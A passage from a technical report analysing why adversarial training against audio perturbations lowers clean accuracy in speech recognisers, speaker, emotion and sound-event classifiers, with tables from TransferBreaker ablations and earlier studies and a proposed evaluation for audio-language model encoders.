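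Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on small convolutional networks that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They trained some networks with an explicit gradient penalty and others with one-step attacks or seven-step PGD. All these methods produced nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. A weak penalty hardly affected accuracy, but beyond a certain strength accuracy fell quickly, while many of the remaining attacks were still invisible to a human. They also found that the last few points of accuracy in ordinary training came with considerably larger gradients. If speech recognisers behave in the same way, a penalty would reduce accuracy most in the most accurate ones, which would fit the large relative loss of accuracy in Polish.

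The linear approximation holds only for small perturbations, and those used for speech may be too large. Nafez and colleagues use the same derivation for speech and argue that noise at 27 dB is faint enough for it, partly because of the image results, where the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) bases a training method on another linear approximation. The method matched three-step PGD training for perturbations up to 2% of the size of the input (an SNR of about 34 dB) and 40-step training up to 1.2% (about 38 dB), but fell behind for larger ones. Noise at 27 dB is 4.5% of the size of the speech, and the 22 dB noise that Nafez and colleagues train on is 7.9%. A different approximation might hold for larger perturbations, but it seems safer to use the derivation to explain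 why clean accuracy falls than to predict by how much.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

The best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a classification problem in which no model can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model sees one strong feature and many weak ones. With 100 weak features, suitable numbers are

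$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{101} \sim \mathcal{N}(0.3\,y,\ 1)$$

The sign of the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. A weak feature has a mean of only 0.3 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 weak features has the same mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is only 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training will favour it over the strong feature.

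Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. The average of the weak features, measured in the direction of the true label, falls from 0.3 to −0.3, and the classifier that was right 99.9% of the time is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Making the model robust therefore raises its clean error rate from 0.1% to 5%.

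The gradient penalty explains why training takes weight off the weak features. Suppose the model has one unit of weight to distribute. If it spreads the unit over the weak features, they add 0.3 on average to the score for the right answer, and the attacker can subtract 0.6. If it puts the unit on the strong feature, that feature adds 1 whenever it is right, and the attacker can still subtract only 0.6.

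Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this problem a model with a clean error rate of $e$ can't have an accuracy above $19e$ under attack (19 is 0.95/0.05). A model with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. The limit comes from the problem itself, so more data doesn't raise it. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variation in which the best possible classifier gets 94.4% accuracy on clean inputs, while a robust one gets 88.0% on both clean and attacked inputs.

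If the attack budget allows a shift of only 0.1 instead of 0.6, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack, more often than the strong feature. The strong feature becomes the better choice only when the shift exceeds about 0.14. Adversarial training could therefore leave clean accuracy unchanged with a small budget and lower it by several points with a larger one, much like the plateau and fall in the image experiments.

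A shift of 0.6 isn't faint when the features have a standard deviation of 1, but the shift an attacker needs shrinks as the number of features grows. With 10,000 weak features, a mean of 0.03 is enough for 99.9% accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 reverses the mean's sign. That shift corresponds to an SNR of about 24 dB, which lies between the training and test budgets of Nafez and colleagues. A few seconds of speech contain more than 10,000 samples, so a recogniser could be pooling many faint cues, though the example doesn't show whether it does. Such pooling would also help explain why attacks computed on a public model work on models fine-tuned from it, because, as Tsipras and colleagues point out, any model trained on the same kind of data will pick up the same weak features.

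### Whether the loss is necessary

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off is not inherent, at least for image classification. In four datasets, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any one pixel. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, this distance was always at least three times the usual perturbation budget. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.21, and the usual budget is 0.031.

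They then proved that such a gap makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class of the closest possible example. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier is always right, with or without the attack. The proof does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because its weak features follow overlapping bell curves that leave no gap between the classes.

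I would not put much weight on the proof alone.

The classifier requires every possible example of each class, and training on a finite dataset is not guaranteed to produce anything like it.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean test images and adversarial training gave 83.5%. The adversarially trained network still classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly. Under attack, it got 93.5% of the training images right but only 43.5% of the test images. The network had the capacity to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but its accuracy and robustness didn't fully carry over to new ones.

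If poor generalisation is the problem, standard remedies should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised the best clean accuracy among the robust networks from 92.4% to 95.2%, closing over half of the gap to the 96.7% reached by ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, the best accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 86.4%, still more than 7 points behind ordinary training.

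The gap hasn't closed since. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Nafez and colleagues cite clean accuracies of 87.8% for the best standard models and 77.0% for the best robust ones, from work published in 2022 and 2023. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcut correlations that hold only in the training environment, and proposes building models on causal features instead. But its argument is about changes of environment and may not apply to computed noise.

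The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a real dataset, but add that current models might still rely on fragile features, in which case robust training would lower their accuracy. Both camps expect current methods of adversarial training to lower clean accuracy, but they disagree on whether to expect a better method to avoid that loss.

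For speech, whether the loss is avoidable depends on the distance from a recording to the nearest sound that a listener would transcribe differently, which may be short. Measuring the distance between recordings wouldn't settle this, because even two recordings of the same sentence differ by far more than any of these budgets, so almost any collection of speech would pass the test. Nafez and colleagues set the budget by the average power of the whole recording. A consonant 20 dB quieter than that average has a local SNR of only 2 dB at the training budget, so an attacker could nearly mask it. Some loss may therefore be unavoidable for words that can't be identified from context without a quiet consonant.

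But part of the loss in clean accuracy for speech clearly comes from the training method. In Polish and Portuguese, TransferBreaker's white-box robustness is within 0.6 points of standard adversarial fine-tuning for both Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0. It lowers clean accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in those four cases, compared with 4.7 for the standard method. About a quarter of the standard method's loss therefore brings no extra robustness against either kind of attack. Longer training doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since the standard method still had a higher clean WER in Polish after twice as many epochs.

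The effect of more training data is harder to judge. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few images of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy because it acted as data augmentation. With more images, it reduced clean accuracy. TransferBreaker's results fit this pattern loosely. Its training raised Whisper-medium's clean WER by a relative 11% on Finnish and 7% on Vietnamese, with under three hours of speech, compared with 25% on 30 hours of Polish. It never improved clean WER, perhaps because pretraining had already given the recogniser enough data. The languages also differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

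Adversarial fine-tuning on 1,000 hours would better test whether clean accuracy falls because the recogniser depends on fragile features or because it generalises poorly. The loss of clean accuracy should shrink if the cause is poor generalisation, but persist or grow if it is fragile features, since ordinary fine-tuning would make better use of them. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of Polish, but not adversarially.

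### Long outputs and large vocabularies

Nafez and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is worse in speech recognition than in image classification. An image classifier makes one choice, often among ten or a thousand classes, while Whisper chooses from more than 50,000 tokens at every step, and a transcript may take dozens of steps. They argue that making all these choices insensitive to every perturbation within the budget constrains the model too much.

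A large vocabulary could matter because it puts more alternatives close to the right answer. Images of a dog and a lorry differ in thousands of pixels, whereas two forms of a Polish noun may differ only in the final vowel. To tell the two forms apart, the model has to change its answer over a short distance in the input. This requires a steep gradient, which the penalty discourages.

Transcript length can affect accuracy because one perturbation covers the whole recording, and the model has to keep every token stable against it with the same encoder. Whisper's decoder also builds on its own earlier tokens, so a small loss of accuracy early in a sentence can cause further errors. A longer transcript doesn't automatically raise WER, though, because WER is an average over words.

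A larger output vocabulary could plausibly make clean accuracy fall more, but Nafez and colleagues didn't test this separately, and their main results give it little support. The two CTC models choose among characters, a far smaller set than Whisper's tokens, yet they lose more clean accuracy on average. Whisper's decoder may use context to recover some of what the encoder loses, which would more than offset the effect of the larger vocabulary. Differences in pretraining could also explain the result.

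The relative increase in clean errors isn't unusually high in speech either. In the ImageNet figures above, the best robust models make 88% more errors on clean images than the best standard ones, while standard adversarial fine-tuning adds 24% to the errors of the four recognisers. The budgets and training methods are too different for a close comparison. The difficulty of speech is clearer under attack, where the defended recognisers still get more than half of the words wrong if the attacker has their weights.

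### Which model the training attacks target

Nafez and colleagues varied several parts of their method on Polish. The table gives WER in percent on clean speech and under attacks transferred from the public model. "Matching" is the last term of TransferBreaker's loss, which ties the encoder's output to the public encoder's. The full method uses matching and an adversarial weight of 4.

| Training | Whisper-medium, clean | Whisper-medium, attacked | wav2vec 2.0, clean | wav2vec 2.0, attacked |
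|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.2 | 86.2 |
| Standard adversarial, 4 epochs | 12.9 | 44.0 | 17.3 | 33.7 |
| Standard adversarial, 8 epochs | 12.5 | 41.5 | 17.0 | 31.4 |
| Attacks on public model only | 11.0 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Attacks on public model only, with matching | 10.8 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 22.5 |
| TransferBreaker without matching | 12.8 | 28.4 | 16.4 | 26.5 |
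| TransferBreaker, full | 12.0 | 24.2 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| TransferBreaker, adversarial weight 2 | 11.5 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 25.6 |
| TransferBreaker, adversarial weight 6 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 24.9 |

Differences of a few tenths may again be due to chance.

Computing the training attacks only on the frozen public model lowers Whisper-medium's clean WER on Polish from 12.9% to 11.0%. Adversarial training then adds 1.4 points to clean WER instead of 3.3. Nafez and colleagues made the same comparison for three recognisers in three languages, and clean WER fell in all nine cases. The average increase from adversarial training dropped from 4.6 points to 2.3.

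The first-order derivation suggests why. Let $u(x)$ be the direction of the attack on the public model. The loss on the perturbed recording is then approximately

$$L(x,y) + \epsilon\,\nabla_x L(x,y) \cdot u(x)$$

The penalty now covers one direction for each recording instead of the whole gradient, so the model can stay sensitive in other directions, including those that carry information about the words.

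An attacker can exploit those other directions. If the attacker has the fine-tuned weights, a white-box attack on the Polish models gives a WER 8 to 9 points higher than after standard adversarial fine-tuning. Without the weights, an attack computed on a similar model still raises Whisper-medium's WER to 57.6%, compared with 44.1% for the full TransferBreaker method. The lower-compute training therefore suits a developer who keeps the weights private and expects only simple transferred attacks, but it is a poor choice for anyone who publishes the weights.

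### How much weight and how many epochs

Whisper-medium's clean WER rises from 11.5% to 12.0% to 13.2% as the weight on the adversarial loss increases from 2 to 4 to 6. Its WER under transferred attack falls from 25.9% to 24.2%, then rises slightly to 24.8%. The pattern is similar for wav2vec 2.0, so increasing the weight from 4 to 6 raises clean WER without improving robustness.

The penalty formula is consistent with the lack of a robustness gain when the adversarial weight $\lambda$ rises from 4 to 6. The factor $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ is 0.67, 0.80 and 0.86 at weights of 2, 4 and 6, so the last increase hardly strengthens the penalty. The formula does not explain why Whisper-medium's clean WER rises by 1.2 points, though this may be partly chance. A larger adversarial weight also reduces the relative weight of the matching term, which helps Whisper on clean speech.

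Nafez and colleagues chose a weight of 4 as the best balance, but 2 looks better for most uses. By the break-even formula, a weight of 4 gives Whisper-medium fewer errors overall only if at least 23% of the speech it receives is adversarial. For wav2vec 2.0, the threshold is 47%. They didn't report results for a weight below 2, which might reduce clean accuracy even less.

Doubling standard adversarial fine-tuning from four epochs to eight lowers clean WER from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper-medium and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec 2.0. WER under attack also falls, by 2.5 and 2.3 points respectively, so four epochs were evidently too few for the best results. The gap in clean WER between adversarial and ordinary fine-tuning may not have shrunk, however, because eight epochs of ordinary fine-tuning might also have lowered clean WER. Nafez and colleagues don't report that figure.

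### Tying the encoder to its original output

The matching term lowers Whisper-medium's clean WER from 12.8% to 12.0% but raises wav2vec 2.0's from 16.4% to 16.8%. Differences this small would mean little in one language, but the pattern repeats in Portuguese and Arabic. Whisper-medium improves by 0.8 points in all three languages, while wav2vec 2.0 gets worse by 0.4 to 0.6. MMS-1B barely changes. Robustness to transferred attacks improves by 1.7 to 4.7 points in all nine combinations of model and language.

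The term does two things at once. With $h$ for the encoder in training and $h_0$ for the public encoder, the difference it penalises splits into two parts:

$$h(x+\delta) - h_0(x) = \underbrace{h(x+\delta) - h(x)}_{\text{effect of the attack}} + \underbrace{h(x) - h_0(x)}_{\text{drift during fine-tuning}}$$

Reducing the attack's effect makes the encoder more robust, and reducing the drift keeps its output close to the public model's output before fine-tuning.

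To separate the two, Nafez and colleagues also trained models whose target was the current encoder's own output for the clean recording, which does not limit drift. They treated this target as fixed at each step because otherwise the encoder could minimize the loss term by giving every recording the same output. In Polish, Whisper-medium's clean WER was 12.8% without matching, 12.5% with its own output as the target and 12.0% with the public encoder's. For wav2vec 2.0, the corresponding figures were 16.4%, 16.6% and 16.8%. Holding the encoder near its original output seems to reduce clean WER for Whisper but increase it for wav2vec 2.0.

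The most likely reason is that the models can adapt to the new data in different places. Whisper has a large decoder that can learn Polish spelling and the style of the transcripts while the encoder's output stays close to the original. wav2vec 2.0 has only a single output layer after its encoder, so nearly all of the adaptation has to happen in the encoder, where the matching term penalizes it. But MMS-1B has the same design and shows almost no effect, so this can't be the full explanation.

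Varying the strength of the term gives similar results. As the strength increases from 0 to 1, 2.5 and 5, the clean WER of wav2vec 2.0 rises from 16.4% to 16.5%, 16.8% and 17.0%. Whisper-medium's falls from 12.8% to 12.4% and 12.0%, then rises to 12.7%, so too strong a tie to the original output is harmful even for Whisper.

Nafez and colleagues also estimated how far a perturbation moves the encoder's output. In Polish, matching reduced the squared distance by about two-thirds for Whisper-medium and nine-tenths for wav2vec 2.0. But wav2vec 2.0 gained less robustness to transferred attacks than Whisper-medium (1.7 points, compared with 4.2) and lost accuracy on clean speech. Making an encoder less sensitive doesn't necessarily make it better, perhaps because some of the lost sensitivity carried information about the words.

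### The training budget

Nafez and colleagues never varied the perturbation budget in training, although the penalty formula and the example of Tsipras and colleagues suggest that it should strongly affect how much clean accuracy falls. They used louder noise in training than in testing because training noise doesn't have to be imperceptible, and because a larger budget makes up for using only ten attack steps.

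Training at 27 dB would reduce the maximum amplitude of the noise, and with it the first-order penalty, by 44%. The loss of clean accuracy might shrink by more or less than that, depending on whether 22 dB lies on the plateau or the steep part of the curve. Measuring clean and attacked WER in a few runs at 27 and 32 dB would show how much of the 3.3-point loss in Polish comes from training against louder noise than the attacker can use.

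## Losses in recognising speakers, emotions and sound events

Users of an audio-language model may ask who is speaking, whether a caller sounds angry or what is making a background noise, so its encoder has to pass on more than words. In experiments from 2020 to 2022, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of small speaker recognisers by 2 to 3 points and that of sound-event classifiers by a sixth to a quarter. More recently, it improved the recognition of birds in field recordings. Researchers trained all these models on the task they tested. Training an encoder only on transcripts does less to preserve information other than words, so the encoder could lose more of it, but this is still a hypothesis.

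### Measures for each ability

In speaker verification, a system compares two recordings and accepts them as the same speaker if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system reject more genuine pairs and accept fewer impostor pairs. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. If a system rejects 30 of 1,000 genuine pairs and accepts 30 of 1,000 impostor pairs at the same threshold, its EER is 3%. Closed-set identification is a simpler task, measured by accuracy, in which the model picks the speaker from a fixed list of speakers in its training data.

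Accuracy is also the usual measure for emotion recognition. Emotional speech datasets often contain much more of one emotion than another, so many researchers calculate accuracy for each emotion separately and then average the results. Otherwise a model could score well by always predicting "neutral".

For sound events, accuracy works if each recording contains one sound. If several can occur together, researchers use mean average precision. For each type of sound, they rank all recordings by the model's confidence that the sound is present. At each recording that does contain the sound, they calculate what share of the recordings ranked so far contain it, and then they average these shares. If three recordings contain a dog and the model ranks them first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, which average 0.87. The final score is the mean over all types of sound.

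### What a transcription loss leaves unprotected

Speech recognition aims to minimise the differences between speakers, while speaker recognition treats the differences between speech sounds as noise, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*.

Suppose that the encoder's output has a part $w$, which affects the transcript, and a part $v$, which carries everything else, such as the voice and the background. Small changes in $v$ leave the transcription loss $L$ as it is:

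$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0$$

The training loss therefore doesn't depend on whether the encoder keeps $v$, which is also true of ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial training might damage $v$ more because the same layers compute $v$ and $w$. The easiest way to make $w$ insensitive to faint noise may be for the early layers to discard faint detail in general, which would also remove equally faint cues from $v$.

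Nafez and colleagues trained their models to withstand noise 22 dB below the speech. A dog barking in the next room can be just as quiet, so an encoder trained this way may discard the bark too. Fine spectral differences between two similar voices could be just as vulnerable. Emotion may be safer, since much of it lies in pitch, loudness and tempo. Noise at this level can't turn a shout into a murmur, so an encoder could be robust and still represent these cues, although a transcription loss does little to encourage that.

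If this explanation is right, TransferBreaker's matching term should help, because it applies to the whole of the encoder's output, including $v$.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher could fine-tune three copies of an encoder on the same transcripts: one without attacks, one with standard adversarial training and one with matching added. The researcher would then freeze all three and train small classifiers on their outputs to recognise speakers, emotions and sounds. If the hypothesis is right, the standard adversarial encoder should have the lowest accuracy, and adding matching should recover accuracy. The hypothesis would be wrong if the standard adversarial encoder did as well as the one trained without attacks. If both did much worse than the released encoder, the main cause would be training on transcripts, with or without attacks.

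The experiments below don't make this comparison. They measure how much an ability declines when the training loss rewards it directly, which is probably the more favourable case.

### Speakers

The three speaker identification experiments are similar enough to compare. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, used 100 hours of LibriSpeech from 251 speakers, training on 90% of each speaker's recordings and testing on the rest. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, used the same speech and nearly the same network. Chen and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on these speakers. All three experiments trained with ten-step PGD and capped the noise at an amplitude of 0.002, or an SNR of about 30 dB. The table gives identification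 accuracy in percent. The attacks are white-box PGD, with 40 steps for Pal and colleagues and 100 for the others.

| Experiment | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | 94 | 92 | 0 | 43 |
| Pal and colleagues | 99.6 | 97.3 | 0 | 75.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 99.1 | 95.7 | 0 | 53.8 |

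The loss of 2.0 to 3.4 points is small compared with the gain under attack, but it is a large relative increase in errors for Pal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, whose ordinary models made very few mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' test set of 2,887 recordings, the number misidentified rose from about 27 to about 125. The error rate of Pal and colleagues' model became six times as high, while that of Jati and colleagues' model rose by a third, from 6% to 8%. As with transcription in Polish, the more accurate models had the larger relative increases.

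Training length may explain much of the difference between the two 2020 results. Jati and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, and Pal and colleagues for 200 with a different optimiser. Accuracy fell by nearly the same number of points in both, but the better-trained network had far fewer errors to begin with, so its errors rose by a larger proportion. Measuring the damage against a poorly trained baseline would therefore make it look mild.

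Training with a one-step attack saves compute, but in two experiments it gave little or no protection against multi-step attacks. In the experiment by Jati and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 82% and left the model with 0% accuracy under the 100-step attack. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, one-step training gave 97.6% clean accuracy, slightly more than ten-step training, but only 9.6% under the 40-step attack.

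Pal and colleagues also tried to improve the training attack. Their hybrid attack raises the usual loss, pushes the model's outputs for perturbed recordings away from those for clean ones, and narrows the gap between the scores of the correct speaker and the highest-scoring wrong one. Training with it gave 97.7% accuracy on clean speech, compared with 97.3% for ordinary PGD training, and raised accuracy under the 40-step attack from 75.6% to 78.8%. The difference on clean speech is only about a dozen recordings, so it may be due to chance. Training with the attack that used only the distance between outputs, without speaker labels, gave the lowest clean accuracy, at 96.1%.

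Jati and colleagues also tested a direct penalty on sensitivity, which applies when the model's output changes too much relative to the change in the input. Clean accuracy rose to 96%, which they attributed to less overfitting. However, the penalised model trained for 2,500 epochs, so the extra training may explain the gain instead. The model had no resistance to the 100-step attack.

Chen and colleagues achieved the most effective defence by combining adversarial training with feature compression, which groups similar frames of the recording and replaces each group with its average. Adding compression reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 3.4 points to 1.3 and raised accuracy under the 100-step attack from 53.8% to 85.5%. A speech encoder could hardly use this method, because the version that did best doesn't preserve the order of the frames. Order matters little for identifying a voice,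 but transcription requires it.

These networks are tiny by current standards. The one Jati and colleagues used has 219,000 weights, less than a thousandth as many as XLSR. The task is also narrower than an audio-language model's. None of the three experiments measured an equal error rate (EER) after adversarial training, and Jati and colleagues leave verification to future work. Telling unfamiliar speakers apart may require finer distinctions than identifying one of 251 known speakers, in which case the loss would be larger.

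The true loss in speaker recognition could also be smaller than the measured loss. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, so a speaker's training and test recordings often share a microphone and a room. An ordinary model can use the faint sound of the equipment to identify the speaker. If adversarial training removed mainly that clue, accuracy in these tests would fall even though the model recognised voices as well as before. Testing each speaker on a different microphone from the one used in training would distinguish the loss of this clue from a loss of information about the voice.

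### Emotions

Figures for emotion recognition before and after adversarial training are hard to find. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Rana and Qadir, 2018) is an early source, but it doesn't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean speech. Its recurrent network used a standard set of acoustic measurements to sort recordings into positive and negative emotions. On clean speech, the network was 68.4% accurate on one collection (FAU-AIBO) and 56.4% on another (IEMOCAP). Guessing would give 50% on either.

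Latif and colleagues took their "adversarial" noise from recordings of a café, a meeting and a station. They scaled it to resemble the noise already present in each utterance and did not compute it from the model's gradients. At the highest noise level, the error rate rose from 31.7% to 56.9% on FAU-AIBO and from 43.6% to 66.9% on IEMOCAP. Training with this noise reduced errors on noisy speech, as expected of noise augmentation. The paper doesn't report how the retrained models did on clean speech. The IEMOCAP model had little accuracy to lose, since it started at 56.4%.

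*SISER* (2026) uses "adversarial training" in a different sense from this report, to mean removing the speaker's identity from the encoder's output so that a speaker classifier can do no better than guess. The aim is to recognise emotion equally well in any voice. A developer may therefore want to discard information for emotion recognition that speaker recognition needs, which is a problem for a single encoder that has to serve both tasks.

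Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) provide some indirect evidence from music. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, they trained networks to predict eight ratings, such as sadness, tension and energy, for 360 excerpts from film soundtracks. They trained the adversarial versions with a 50-step attack on the spectrogram, but only in every fifth epoch. They chose this interval because it balanced performance on clean music against robustness in preliminary experiments, so more frequent attacks presumably reduced clean performance further.

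Another network from Hoedt and colleagues had to pass all its information through seven qualities that musicians can rate, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic stability. Without adversarial training, it was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks. Broad qualities like these evidently carry a good deal of musical emotion and are hard to disturb with faint noise. If pitch, loudness and tempo do the same in speech, an encoder could become robust without losing much information about the speaker's mood. But Hoedt and colleagues trained their network to predict the seven qualities, and a transcription loss would not train an encoder to predict pitch, loudness or tempo.

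### Sound events

The largest losses are in environmental sounds. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) fine-tuned six image-recognition networks on spectrograms, which are in effect pictures of sound, and then trained them on one-step attacks. They used UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 recordings of up to four seconds in ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and barking dogs, and ESC-50, which has 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes.

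The experiments used Fourier and wavelet spectrograms, each with and without added harmonic features, which describe how the pitches in a recording relate to one another. Accuracy fell in all 48 combinations of network, spectrogram and collection. The table gives means over the six networks.

| Input | ESC-50, ordinary training | ESC-50, drop | UrbanSound8K, ordinary training | UrbanSound8K, drop |
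|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 67.5 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 15.6 |
| Wavelet | 68.9 | 13.6 | 89.1 | 17.0 |
| Fourier with harmonic features | 68.2 | 23.3 | 88.4 | 22.3 |
| Wavelet with harmonic features | 68.8 | 20.1 | 89.4 | 24.1 |

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues call the drop in accuracy both a percentage and a ratio, so it isn't clear whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. The loss is considerable either way. Average accuracy on UrbanSound8K after adversarial training would be 69% if they mean points and 71% if they mean a share. On ESC-50, it would be 52% or 57%, respectively.

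Harmonic features raised ordinary accuracy by less than a point in all but one case, where they slightly lowered it. But they made the average drop under attack much larger, and more than doubled it for Fourier spectrograms on ESC-50. The networks may have relied on fine harmonic detail that a small perturbation can easily corrupt. This fits the idea that faint cues are affected most, although the extra features also gave the attack more values to alter.

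A speech encoder would not necessarily suffer the same losses. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues limited the perturbation by its total size on the spectrogram, which doesn't convert to an SNR. They describe adding attacked examples to the original data, but the loss function they give includes only the attacked ones. If the training gave no weight to clean recordings, that alone could explain much of the fall. As with speaker recognition, one-step training gave little protection. Stronger attacks still succeeded against every network when allowed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before.

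Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, found the opposite effect with a better method. They trained mostly on recordings aimed at a particular bird and tested on recordings from microphones left running outdoors, which picked up several species at once along with wind and traffic. Adversarial training raised mean average precision on these unattacked test recordings by up to a relative 10.5%, which would take a score of 0.40 to about 0.44.

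The baseline was sound because the ordinary models had the same data, augmentations and settings, without the adversarial components. The method keeps a loss on clean recordings and adds a term that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked recordings. It also perturbs the network's weights during training, which helps the robustness carry over to new data. Heinrich and colleagues also tried attacks that maximise the change in the network's internal representation instead of its classification error. With these attacks, the gain was at most 7.9%.

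Much of the gain probably comes from the difference between training and test recordings. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues tested on held-out recordings from the same collections, where faint details that helped in training were still reliable. In the bird experiment, many such details would have come from the recording conditions, so a network that didn't rely on them had an advantage. The gains on telephone speech after TransferBreaker follow the same pattern. But the two experiments' training methods differ too much to tell how much of the contrast comes from the data.

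An audio-language model will often process recordings made on unfamiliar phones and in unfamiliar rooms, so the bird result may be more relevant. Developers should measure the loss on both familiar and unfamiliar recordings, because testing only on familiar ones could make adversarial training look much worse than it would be in use.

### How one attack reaches every task

*Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) measured the vulnerability of two self-supervised encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. It used SUPERB, a benchmark that freezes a pretrained encoder and trains a small model on its output for each of several speech tasks. Neither encoder had any adversarial training, so the results do not show what losses such a defence would cause.

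The attacker in this experiment knows the encoder but not the task. With $\bar h$ for the average of the encoder's layers, the attack looks for the perturbation that moves this average as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\bar h(x+\delta) - \bar h(x)\big\|_2$$

The table gives results for wav2vec 2.0 in percent, averaged over three repetitions with 100 recordings per task. The random noise had the same power as the attack.

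| Task and measure | Clean | Random noise | Attack computed on HuBERT | Attack computed on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER) | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
| Speaker identification (accuracy) | 100 | 97.7 | 87.7 | 81.3 |
| Speaker verification (accuracy) | 100 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 91.7 |
| Emotion (accuracy) | 100 | 95.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |

Wu and colleagues presumably chose recordings that the model already handled correctly, because no emotion recogniser is right every time. The clean scores therefore don't measure its normal accuracy. The drops in score show that one perturbation of the encoder can damage every ability at once, even if the attacker doesn't know what the developer has built on top.

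Adversarial training with a transcription loss uses attacks designed to change the transcript, so it may never produce the perturbations that change the apparent speaker or mood. Protection tends not to extend far beyond the attacks used in training. For example, Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained model identified almost no speakers correctly under an attack based on signal processing, just like the undefended model. An encoder could lose some information about voices and emotions and still be vulnerable to attacks on speaker and emotion recognition.

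Training against the attack of Wu and colleagues might avoid this, because the attack needs no transcripts and the encoder would have to keep its whole output stable. Heinrich and colleagues describe similar methods for images, including one that trains the model to restore its agreement with a frozen teacher, but say that such work on audio is scarce. Pal and colleagues got poor clean accuracy with their label-free attack, so this approach may have its own losses.

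### Swapping the encoder in an audio-language model

The most direct way to measure the losses would be to put an adversarially trained encoder into an audio-language model and compare it with an ordinary one. None of the experiments above did so. It would require an open model with a single encoder and four steps:

1. Fine-tune two copies of the encoder on the same transcribed speech for the same number of epochs, one of them with attacks at 22 dB.
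2. Freeze both encoders and the language model, and retrain the adapter for each on the same mixture of speech, emotional speech and other sounds. Without this step, the adapter would receive vectors it had never learned to read, and the result would exaggerate the loss.
3. Measure WER, EER, emotion accuracy and mean average precision for sound events on clean recordings. The EER requires a similarity score, which researchers could compute from the encoder's output or from the model's confidence that two voices match.
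4. Repeat all four measurements under attacks with the same perturbation budget, once with attacks on the transcript and once with attacks on the ability in question.

Training a third encoder with the matching term would test the hypothesis about discarded cues and require modest extra compute. The comparison should also include the original encoder, to show what fine-tuning on transcripts does by itself.

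The test has to be large enough to detect losses like those in the speaker experiments. Suppose both models answer the same $n$ questions, and on a share $d$ of them exactly one model is right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the models differ in this way on 10% of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1 point, so a 2-point loss would be just detectable. Detecting a 1-point loss would take about 4,000 questions for each ability.

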